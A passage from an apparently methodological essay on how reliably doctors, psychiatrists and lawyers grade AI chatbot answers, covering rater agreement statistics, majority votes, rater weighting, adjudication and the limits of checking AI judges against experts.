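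Yu and colleagues gave their raters a list of essential content and important errors for each question, based on clinical guidelines. The raters also discussed 30 practice answers first. They had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.854 on whether an answer was safe, and the majority judged 30 of the 252 answers unsafe. If individual raters flagged answers at about that rate, a second rater would have confirmed an "unsafe" label about 87% of the time (author's calculation), compared with 52% for a failing grade in HealthBench.

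Some of the unsafe answers contained errors that were easy to recognise. Kimi K2.6 stated that a diagnosis required more than three positive tests out of three. Doubao, another Chinese chatbot, recommended limiting fluids to as little as 600 to 800 ml a day without asking about urine output or heart failure. Specialists using a guideline should agree about such errors, and a key is worth writing for a hospital that wants to catch them. HealthBench's shared criteria cover many subjects and often leave the physician to decide what is appropriate, so lower agreement is unsurprising.

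The kidney study also used established checklists for health information, which were more reliable than overall impressions. One checklist awards points if a text names its author, gives its sources, discloses its funding and has a date. Its single-rater ICC was 0.850, compared with 0.678 for a five-point rating of overall quality. Raters can easily check whether an answer has a date, but having one doesn't make the answer safe.

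### What a high ICC can miss

Reliable ratings of individual answers don't guarantee a reliable assessment of the model. Zhang and colleagues submitted each of their 30 questions twice to every model. The two specialists agreed well on individual answers, with a single-rater ICC of 0.79 for accuracy. But the accuracy scores of GPT-5.4's first and second answers to the same question were unrelated, with an ICC of −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.31). For other models and dimensions, this ICC between repeated answers was as high as 0.68.

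Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes, which they can't separate with their data. Most answers scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to measure, and the model may also have answered better on one occasion than on the other. If the second cause is important, evaluators need to collect several answers to each question.

A small panel also gives little evidence of how other doctors would grade. With two raters, the estimate of how much doctors differ in leniency comes from a single comparison, so the ICC could look excellent because the two happened to be equally strict. Both of Zhang and colleagues' specialists had also reviewed the questions before the study began. Their single-rater ICC of 0.89 for destigmatisation, meaning non-judgmental language, is good evidence that they applied the written examples consistently. However, no patients helped to write or score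 this part of the rubric, and patients might find different phrases judgmental.

Vollmer and colleagues tested whether giving a model access to the guideline improved its answers. They removed citations that would have revealed which answers had used it, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the surgeons expected guideline-based answers to be better, they could all have rated them too generously without lowering the ICC.

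The average score of the customised GPT-5 system with guideline access also rose from 3.80 in the first round of grading to 4.78 in the second, on a five-point scale. Vollmer and colleagues think the surgeons' expectations contributed to the rise. The ICC for the panel's average was about 0.96 in both rounds, because the surgeons' scores had moved together. The 0.98-point rise was larger than the 0.61-point benefit of guideline access in the surgeons' second-round ratings, so Vollmer and colleagues compared scores only within a round. They also gave more weight to measures that didn't depend on the surgeons, such as whether the passages an answer cited were among those the system had retrieved.

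## When experts disagree about standards

The specialists who rated answers about kidney disease and oral cancer had guidelines that largely settled what a correct answer was. No guidelines settle how to reply to someone who hints at suicide to the same degree. When Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate AI answers to such messages, the psychiatrists agreed with each other much less than the specialists had, and they later gave different accounts of what a good answer should do.

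### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues collected 90 answers each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The users' messages varied in the risk involved, its severity and how openly the user described it. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then independently scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

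| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
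| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Jafari and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.269 for all the factors pooled. That is higher than the 0.21 average of the eight separate figures, probably because pooling also counts agreement that some factors score higher than others. A developer who needs labels for one factor should use that factor's figure.

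The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other risks. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most divisive category, but their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher. The averages for all ten types of risk are within 0.15 points of one another, so the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about all of them.

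The scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that the psychiatrists judged overall risk rather than each one separately. The rubric may explain part of the correlation, because an answer with no harmful content gets a 5 on both scales by definition, and most of the harm scores were near the top.

### One psychiatrist's rule about disclaimers

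The boundaries factor measured how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits and advised professional help where needed. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2. In an interview afterwards, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, which few answers contained. C wanted this reminder because an AI system can't know how isolated users are or whom they might turn to. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

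The interviews showed broader differences in priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the answer would encourage the user to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

C's threshold explains much of the low reliability on boundaries. Differences in leniency account for roughly 60% to 70% of the variance in the boundary scores, compared with 2.4% in HealthBench. Without those differences, the ICC would be about 0.2 to 0.3, similar to the ICCs for the other factors (author's calculations from the published averages and counts, assuming that B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point).

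C was strict overall but gave the highest scores of the three on both harm factors. Correcting for that overall strictness would have raised C's harm scores even further. HealthBench's 2.4% measures only general leniency, so it doesn't rule out similar differences between physicians over particular criteria.

In the rubric that Jafari and colleagues published, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave high harm scores, so if C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were safer than the other two did, but less adequate. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C thought the answers were more harmful, and see this as part of a coherent outlook.

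Some of the statistics also make the disagreement look more dramatic than it was. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when some raters consistently score higher than others. If one rater gave every answer a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be −0.5 (author's calculation), although their scores never moved in opposite directions.

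Similarly, C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to nearly every answer, so one would expect about 157 even if their scores were unrelated (author's calculation). Because C's scores barely varied, they provide little evidence about how C would have ranked the answers. On the harm factors, the ICC may be low partly because most answers were harmless, which left few differences for the psychiatrists to agree on.

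### Could better calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or adjudication would have resolved the disagreement. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, and the interviews suggested that they understood the task but held different clinical philosophies. There may also be no correct answer. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment.

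The large, consistent gaps between the psychiatrists' averages support part of this argument, because random errors would mostly cancel out over 360 answers. But the study doesn't show that better calibration would have failed. The psychiatrists had one calibration session, and nobody tested whether a clearer rubric or a second session would have brought their scores closer.

The boundaries scale had an obvious gap. Answers scored 2 if they had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if they clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care. An answer that never mentioned being an AI, offered no diagnosis and sent the user to a doctor would match half of each description. Both A and C could have defended their scores from the text, and one added sentence could have specified how to score such answers.

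The designers of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, did write such a rule. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI gets a middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians from a group of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on the test's five dimensions. After training, the clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77. It was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, before they received any feedback on their ratings.

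The comparison is imperfect. The six clinicians all worked for the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have raised agreement. The conversations also varied widely (31% of ratings were in the best category and 24% in the most harmful), and that variation makes a high alpha easier to achieve. The 0.77 covers all five dimensions together, so it can't show how well the disclaimer rule worked. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. Still, the study shows that clinicians can apply a detailed standard fairly consistently, even in a field without a settled standard.

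Raters may conform to the group during a discussion, but researchers can test for this by having them score new answers alone afterwards. In *FactPICO* (2024), a study of AI-written summaries of medical trials, evaluators discussed the documents they had disagreed about most and then independently rated 15 new ones. Agreement was higher on the new documents than on the whole set, so the evaluators had learned something they could apply without the group, though 15 documents is a small test.

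Greater agreement would not show that the chosen standard was right. C might apply the VERA-MH rule faithfully and still think it too lenient. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), the paper that describes the test, the rubric is expected to change as the clinical consensus does. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that experts can't discover through discussion whether an AI must always give a disclaimer. But someone responsible for the system can decide, and raters can then check whether answers comply.

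An evaluator could separate the two problems by asking each psychiatrist to score the same answers under A's rule and then under C's. If they agree closely under each rule, the original disagreement was mainly about which rule to use. If they still disagree, the more likely causes are unclear wording, missing information or slips.

Missing information probably caused some of the disagreement. B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same answer. How much slips contributed is unknown, because no psychiatrist scored an answer twice. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had rated the answers, so their explanations may also be tidier than their reasoning was at the time.

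We can't tell from three US-trained psychiatrists how common these differences are in the profession. The published 95% confidence interval for the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, is far too narrow to reflect how much the result could change with different psychiatrists. Without C, the boundaries result would have looked quite different. Jafari and colleagues fairly describe their findings as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels.

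### Averages

The simplest way to combine ratings is to take their mean. This works well when the raters are trying to measure the same thing and their errors differ, but badly when they hold different standards. Suppose psychiatrists A and B give an answer a 4 for boundaries because it recommends a doctor, and psychiatrist C gives it a 2 because it has no disclaimer. The mean is 3.3, close to the score the rubric gives an answer with a partial disclaimer, though none of the three thought the answer had one.

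The mean can also hide whose standards the ranking reflects. C gave nearly every answer the same boundaries score, so C's scores lowered all the averages but hardly affected their order. A developer who used the averages to pick the best answers would mostly be following A's and B's standards.

### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, the usual method is a majority vote. Its appeal comes from a simple calculation. Suppose two experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

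a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that experts are right more often than not, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If they agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.94

For five experts, the same reasoning gives between 97% and 98% (author's calculations).

Agreement of about 75% is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether answers about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable. Under the same assumptions, each clinician would be right 82% to 87% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right 92% to 95% of the time (author's calculations).

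The assumptions matter a great deal, because experts who share errors can agree just as often while being much less accurate. Suppose 10% of answers contain a fault that every expert misses. On the other 90%, each expert is right five times in six, independently of the others. Two experts would still agree on 75% of answers, but each would be right on only 75%. A majority of three would be right on 83%, and a majority of five on 87%. No panel, however large, could exceed 90% (author's calculations).

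The formula also fails when experts apply different standards. Suppose half of all psychiatrists think an AI must always give a disclaimer, the other half don't, and everyone applies their own rule perfectly. If the two rules give different verdicts on half the answers, two randomly chosen psychiatrists will again agree 75% of the time, because they always agree on the uncontested answers and agree on the rest only if they hold the same rule. On contested answers, a majority vote of three shows only which rule at least two panel members hold. Hiring more psychiatrists would not settle which rule is right, since even if one rule were more popular, a large panel would reliably reveal only its popularity.

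A developer who sees only the 75% can't tell these situations apart. Even comparing a majority vote with a better reference can mislead. In the retinopathy study by Krause and colleagues, three specialists individually detected 74% to 82% of the eyes that the final grades classed as having at least moderate disease. Their majority vote detected 88%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent (author's calculation). But the specialists had discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so the comparison couldn't count any misses that all three shared.

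Finding errors shared by a whole panel requires evidence from outside it. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used an AI judge for this. Medical professionals, students in health professions and AI researchers first checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section. The annotators were unanimous on 1,339 sections, and they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. GPT-5 then looked for errors independently, and medical experts reviewed the sections where there was a disagreement or another reason to suspect an error.

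An individual annotator had found only 21% of the errors identified in the resulting labels. A majority vote would probably find even fewer, as with the missed microaneurysms. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags matched the unanimous labels, but 90% counted as correct after the experts' review.

These figures may overstate how much the annotators missed. The experts saw the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators before giving a final verdict, and a persuasive comment could have swayed them. The experts also sometimes counted missing information or faulty citations, which the annotators' instructions had not covered, so part of the gap again comes from people applying different standards.

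### Weighting raters by accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each rater's accuracy when the true answers are unknown. It starts with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater matches those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

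The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each possible true label. With only two labels, the matrix reduces to the rater's sensitivity and specificity. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses this two-label version to combine automated seizure detectors. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the model amounts to a weighted vote.

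Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, and safe and unsafe answers are equally common. If each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the doctor is right, the first doctor's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.85. The first doctor therefore outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ordinary majority (author's calculations).

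The standard model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. If two doctors share a blind spot, their agreement makes both look accurate, and a third doctor who sees the problem looks unreliable. The same would happen if psychiatrists A and B usually approved answers without a disclaimer and C objected. The model would treat C's objections as mistakes and give C's votes little weight. A and B's standard would prevail because more raters held it, but the result would be presented as an estimate of accuracy.

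The model also needs enough data to fit a confusion matrix for every rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler versions because the original can overfit, fitting chance patterns in the data as well as real ones. Adding some trusted labels helps anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as a starting point when combining the labels of two AI models. When experts dispute the standard, though, someone must first decide whose labels to trust.

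### Adjudication

Adjudication settles disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert to decide. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no standard practice among 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Of these datasets, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more, while the number was not reported for the rest. Some teams discussed disagreements, others took a majority vote, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

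Discussion works best when one expert has seen something the others missed, or when some experts aren't following an existing rule. Some of the specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues had been treating deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a sign of swelling that needed referral, although the protocol specified one disc diameter. They noticed the discrepancy during adjudication and regraded the affected photographs. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers had no equivalent protocol that could settle who was right.

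A senior expert can settle any disagreement, but the result then depends on that person's standards. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), one senior haematologist reviewed the questions on which two annotators disagreed. The study also recorded whether a disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, which separates serious differences from trivial ones. When the two annotators gave the same answer, it became the reference without further review, so any errors they shared stayed in the reference.

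Adjudicators may also disagree with one another. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts reviewed the same 114 suspect sections and agreed on 81% of them. Both found an error in 90 sections, both found none in two, and they disagreed on the other 22. Alpha was 0.05, because almost all the labels were "error" and the experts rarely agreed on which sections had no errors. A separate group of fact-checkers, who relied on published sources, agreed with the medical experts 73% of the time. A different adjudicator would therefore have changed many of the final labels.

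### Keeping all the ratings

An evaluator can keep the whole distribution of expert ratings, such as two psychiatrists in favour of an answer and one against, instead of reducing it to a single label. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that this helps distinguish an AI system that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. They also cite work by Schaekermann and colleagues that separates resolvable from irresolvable disagreements. Keeping the ratings lets an evaluator decide later, after checking the facts, which kind a disagreement is.

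Three ratings are too few to show how opinion divides on a single answer. If two of three psychiatrists approve, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar psychiatrists who would approve runs from 21% to 94% (author's calculation, Wilson interval). The ratings also don't show why the experts disagree, since a lone objector might have made a mistake, noticed an error that the others missed or applied a different standard.

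Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before they begin, and storing it with their ratings. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose priorities match its work. For boundaries, it would be better still if raters recorded whether an answer contains a disclaimer and, separately, whether they think it needs one. The first can be checked, and disagreement on the second would show the developer what has to be decided.

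## Lawyers grading AI work

Like doctors, lawyers grade more consistently when they can check an answer against something fixed. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, includes a question about a car whose owner mortgaged it to one creditor and later handed it to another as a pledge. A garage is also keeping the car until someone pays for repairs. The Chinese Civil Code sets the order of payment (the garage, then the mortgage holder, then the pledge holder), and an answer earns 10 points for giving that order.

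Another question comes from someone whose admirer repeatedly sent them money and later sued for repayment, claiming it was a loan. The user asks how likely the admirer is to win. An answer earns 6 points for concluding that the chance is fairly low but that a court might order partial repayment. No statute gives that probability, and even a ruling wouldn't show whether "fairly low" was right, because weak claims sometimes succeed.

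Both answers apply only in China, so an evaluator needs different lawyers for each legal system. Users also don't always name their jurisdiction. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed on how an answer should handle an unstated jurisdiction before they wrote criteria, so graders don't have to guess.

Grading is harder still under new laws, because there are few outcomes to check the grades against. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. The researchers describe the experts' labels as a snapshot from September 2025, when courts had not yet interpreted the Act and the technical standards meant to clarify it were unfinished.

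Some researchers choose tasks that avoid these problems. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used Korean court rulings as the answer key for the LEGIT benchmark. They tried to exclude cases that left the outcome to the judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, used questions about contracts, so graders could look up the relevant clause. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, asked annotators only which of two pieces of legal reasoning was better.

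| Study | Legal raters | What they judged | Agreement among raters | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | 6, with 3 per excerpt | 120 excerpts, scored 1 to 5 for likely compliance | Alpha 0.651 | Weighted kappa 0.62–0.86 |
| Lee and colleagues | 7, in two groups | 44 answers, covering 300 legal issues | Alpha 0.87 | Alpha 0.62–0.74 for GPT and Gemini models |
| Enguehard and colleagues | 2 | 150 answers about contracts | Raw agreement 0.88 on correctness, 0.54 on relevance | Correlation 0.70 on correctness, 0.35 on relevance |
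| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 300 answers to 50 questions, yes or no on each criterion | – | Kappa 0.589 |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | 500 pairs of reasoning texts | Alpha 0.615 | Kappa 0.756 |

The figures in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, scales and statistics differ.

### Checking answers against a court ruling

The highest alpha, 0.87, comes from the study with the most definite answer key. Lee and colleagues used a language model to break each court ruling into its legal issues. In a life insurance dispute, for example, these might include whether the death was sudden, fortuitous and external. Two groups of lawyers then judged the same AI answers without communicating, recording whether each answer had raised each issue and whether it had reached the court's conclusion.

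Lee and colleagues conclude that their rubrics are objective and unambiguous. The alpha of 0.87 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it measures agreement on the total score out of 10. An answer gets 5 points for predicting the court's final order, up to 2 for raising the right issues and up to 3 for resolving them correctly. Suppose 40% of answers predict the order correctly, the lawyers always agree on that, and each lawyer's issue points have a standard deviation of 1.2. Alpha would be about 0.81 even if one lawyer's issue points were unrelated to another's (author's calculation, with invented figures). A developer who wants to train a model on the labels for single issues would need to know how well the lawyers agree on those labels.

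The answers also varied widely in quality because they came from 12 models, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. As in the medical studies, this variation makes a high alpha easier to reach.

A ruling is also only one court's view, and judges can differ widely on the same case, as in the sentencing study described earlier. LEGIT contains no criminal cases, and its filter should remove many of the disputes where judges have the most freedom, but another court might still have weighed the evidence differently. Answers also get no credit for good arguments that the court never discussed. The lawyers' agreement therefore shows that they can reliably compare an answer with a ruling, but not that they would have given a client the same advice before the ruling.

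When no ruling exists, lawyers have to write the answer key themselves. For each question in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, three experts independently wrote criteria, which the researchers then merged. The process cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, of which 649 passed quality checks. Comparing the experts' drafts before merging them would be a good way to measure how much lawyers differ over what an answer should contain, since agreement on how to apply the finished rubric doesn't measure that.

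### Judging compliance with an untested law

Marino and colleagues asked experts to score how likely each of a set of imaginary high-risk AI systems was to comply with one article of the AI Act. The systems had uses such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and a language model had written the extracts from their technical documentation that the experts read. The experts had the text of the Act but no answer key. They judged the system described rather than the quality of the AI's writing, so the task resembles ordinary compliance work more than grading a chatbot.

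The six experts were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers whose specialisms all included regulation. Marino and colleagues had widened their criteria because few people with expertise in the Act were willing and able to do long annotation tasks. All six attended a training session on the relevant articles.

Marino and colleagues call the resulting alpha of 0.651 too low for strong conclusions. That is fair for one expert's score, but most of their analyses use the median of three experts' scores. If alpha is treated as a single-rater ICC, the average of three scores has a reliability of about 0.85, and the median should be similar (author's calculation).

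This may still be too optimistic for real compliance work. Marino and colleagues instructed the model to make a third of the systems compliant, and 111 of the 360 scores were 5s. Experts can agree on clear cases like these and still disagree about borderline systems, the ones a company would most want advice on.

Much of the disagreement involved two experts whose scores were biased in opposite directions, by −0.917 and +0.600 points. Alpha rises to 0.786 without them. Marino and colleagues kept both to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. This was the right decision, since the data don't show that the other four read the Act correctly.

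A more informative test would keep all six experts but subtract each one's average leaning from their scores. If alpha then rose to nearly 0.79, the experts would mostly agree on how the systems rank and differ over how much doubt counts against a provider, which a regulator could settle with guidance. If alpha barely changed, they would be disagreeing about particular systems, and general guidance on strictness would help less.

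The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The label is the median, 5, so it doesn't show the disagreement. The expert who gave the 1 may have misread the document or found a breach that the other two missed, as happened with small signs of disease in the eye photographs. The experts justified every score in writing, so another lawyer could check which explanation is right.

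Marino and colleagues also asked the experts to flag scores they found hard to assign, but the experts flagged few. Evaluators therefore can't assume that lawyers will identify the answers that need a second opinion.

### Splitting an answer into points

Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal software company Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, tried to raise agreement by having lawyers grade answers one statement at a time. They interviewed four lawyers, who described checking an answer piece by piece, and built a tool that imitates this. A language model splits an answer into separate statements, and a lawyer marks each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds any important points that are missing.

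Two legal experts assessed 150 answers both with the tool and on ordinary five-point scales. On correctness, they agreed on 115 answers with the scales and 132 with the tool (author's tallies from the published fractions). Enguehard and colleagues report this as an 11% improvement, meaning 11 percentage points of raw agreement. On relevance, agreement rose only from 80 answers to 81.

The scoring formulas help explain the difference. Correctness is the number of correct statements divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Relevance combines two fractions, one that falls when a lawyer marks statements as irrelevant and one that falls when a lawyer adds missing points.

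In a published example about payment terms, an answer contains two correct statements and one irrelevant one, and omits that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer doesn't pay. It scores 1 for correctness and 0.67 for relevance. If another lawyer found the irrelevant statement useful and didn't think the answer needed to mention suspension, correctness would stay at 1 but relevance would rise to 1 (author's calculation). Splitting the answer gives both lawyers the same statements to grade, but they still have to judge for themselves what the client needed to know.

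Even the gain on correctness may partly come from the scoring. On the five-point scale, a vague phrase can lead one lawyer to call an answer "completely correct" and another to call it "mostly correct". The tool automatically gives full marks to every answer without an incorrect statement. Enguehard and colleagues note that more than 90% of answers were typically fully correct. At that rate, two lawyers would agree at least 81% of the time by chance (author's calculation), so 0.88 is less impressive than it appears.

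The formula also gives every statement equal weight. An answer with nine correct statements and one error scores 0.9, whether the error is in the address for sending notices or in the limit on the supplier's liability. That difference would matter a great deal to a lawyer giving advice based on the answer.

### Agreement with an AI judge

Several of these studies also report agreement between lawyers and an AI judge, which readers can easily mistake for agreement among the lawyers. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts apply their criteria to six models' answers. On average, an expert and the AI judge gave the same verdict on 79.4% of criteria.

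That figure only loosely limits how often the experts agreed with one another. Two experts who each match the judge 79.4% of the time would agree with each other on every criterion if they differed from the judge on exactly the same ones, on about 67% if their differences from the judge were unrelated, and on only 59% if they never differed from the judge on the same criterion (author's calculations).

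In a study by Hu and colleagues, three annotators with formal legal training compared pairs of AI-written reasoning about criminal, civil and administrative cases. For each pair, they judged which was more helpful and which was more factually correct, and could declare a tie on either. Agreement among the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.615.

Hu and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators chose the same label 96% of the time, though choosing at random among three labels would produce such a majority 78% of the time. If the labels were about equally common, the published figures imply that all three annotators agreed on roughly 64% of comparisons (author's calculations). The single alpha also doesn't show whether they agreed more about facts than about helpfulness, as the contract study suggests they would.

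The AI judge's kappa with the annotators' majority label was higher, at 0.756. A majority label is steadier than one person's, so it is easier to match, and the higher kappa doesn't show that the AI judge is more reliable than the annotators. The same caution applies to Marino and colleagues' best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the median expert.

In the Korean study, by contrast, the lawyers agreed with one another more closely than any AI judge agreed with them. Lee and colleagues examined the errors of one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that it tended to grade too generously, giving credit for legal concepts that resembled the right ones but were different in law.

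### What the designs leave out

Most of these designs couldn't provide estimates of all the variance components needed to explain the lawyers' disagreement. In the Korean study, one randomly chosen model answered each case, so the effect of a hard case can't be separated from the effect of a weak model. A single model wrote all 150 answers about contracts, and only two lawyers graded them, so the estimate of how much lawyers differ in leniency rests on one comparison. Hu and colleagues' annotators saw only one pair of texts for each legal question.

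Chen and colleagues came closest to a complete design. Their three experts scored the same six models on the same 50 questions, so one could estimate all seven components for systems, cases and raters from the individual scores. The estimates of the rater components would be rough because there were only three experts.

The pay also raises a question about how carefully the experts worked. Each received about $1.50 per question for grading six answers, which took roughly 114 yes-or-no verdicts. Lee and colleagues paid about $4 for one lawyer to check one issue (author's calculations).

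None of these designs had the same lawyer grade the same answer twice by the same method, so the results can't show whether a grade reflects the lawyer's considered view of the law or a clause the lawyer overlooked.

### A small pilot

An evaluator could estimate the missing components with ten lawyers, twenty questions and two AI systems. All the lawyers should be qualified in the same jurisdiction, and each question should state the jurisdiction and the date of the law that applies. Ten questions should have a clear answer in statute or case law. The other ten should be questions that two lawyers outside the panel think competent lawyers could reasonably disagree on.

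Every lawyer would score all 40 answers on four criteria:

- whether the answer states the law correctly
- whether it applies the law properly to the facts
- whether it leaves out anything important
- whether its conclusion is defensible

Two weeks later, each lawyer would score eight of the answers again. The order should be random, and nobody should know which system wrote what. Because everyone scores everything, each kind of disagreement leaves its own pattern:

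| Pattern in the scores | Variance component | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer scores everything low | Lawyer | Leniency |
| A lawyer scores one criterion low throughout | Lawyer by criterion | A stricter standard for, say, omissions |
| A lawyer scores both systems low on one question | Lawyer by question | A different view of the law on that question |
| A lawyer favours one system throughout | Lawyer by system | A preference for its style or level of detail |
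| A lawyer's score changes on the second reading | Occasion | A slip or an unstable judgment |

The row for different views of the law works only if both systems reach the same conclusion. If one system predicts that a claim will succeed and the other predicts that it will fail, a lawyer with unusual views would mark one answer down and the other up. Lawyers should therefore write down their own conclusion before reading the answers, so the evaluator can check whether low scores come only from disagreement about the outcome.

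The lawyers in Lee and colleagues' study spent just under nine minutes on each answer. At that speed, each lawyer in the pilot would need about seven hours. At the same rate of $187 an hour, the panel would cost about $13,000, not counting preparation of the questions (author's calculations).

Ten lawyers would still give only a rough estimate of how much leniency varies between lawyers. If the estimated standard deviation were 0.4 points, the true value could be from about 0.28 to 0.73 (author's calculation, assuming normally distributed leniency and ignoring other errors). The repeat readings would produce 80 pairs of scores on each criterion, enough for a fairly precise estimate of how much lawyers' scores change when they grade the same work again.

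The evaluator could then apply the D study formulas given earlier to the components for settled and open questions separately. If lawyers differ little on settled questions, one lawyer per answer may be enough for those, and the money saved could pay for more questions. If lawyers differ consistently on open questions and their written conclusions differ too, the developer would have to decide whether the system should give the majority view or tell users that lawyers disagree.

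## Checking AI judges against experts

When evaluators check an AI judge against doctors, lawyers or other experts, they treat the experts' scores as the standard, including any mistakes. A judge that scored every answer correctly would still appear wrong whenever an expert made a mistake.

### How noisy labels limit agreement

Suppose a doctor's score for an answer is the sum of a true score, meaning the average that all comparable doctors would give, and an error. If the errors are unrelated to the AI judge's scores, they make the doctor's scores vary more without bringing them any closer to the judge's. The correlation between the two therefore shrinks, which statisticians call attenuation:

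observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ_judge × ρ_expert)

ρ_judge and ρ_expert are the reliabilities of the judge's and the expert's scores, and the true correlation is the one we would see if neither set of scores had random error. For a perfect judge, the true correlation and ρ_judge are both 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed √ρ_expert.

Yes-or-no labels put a similar limit on a judge's measured agreement with experts. Two HealthBench physicians gave the same grade 78% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either one only that often (author's calculation).

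A true score in this sense can still be medically wrong. If every doctor overlooked the missing vitamin A in the bariatric answer, marking the answer down for that omission would make an AI judge look less accurate.

### What the MedHELM figures compare

MedHELM is a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, 13 of which ask for free-text answers. A jury of three AI models, all now superseded, scores those answers. To check the jury, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (*MedHELM*, 2025) had 20 clinicians rate 56 of the answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians per answer. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, report 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, and conclude that the jury is a valid substitute for clinician raters.

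If 0.43 were the reliability of a single clinician, a perfect judge could correlate at most √0.43, or 0.66, with one clinician and 0.83 with the mean of three. But the methods section shows that 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average. The reliability of one clinician is then 0.43 / (2 − 0.43) = 0.27, which lowers every ceiling (author's calculations):

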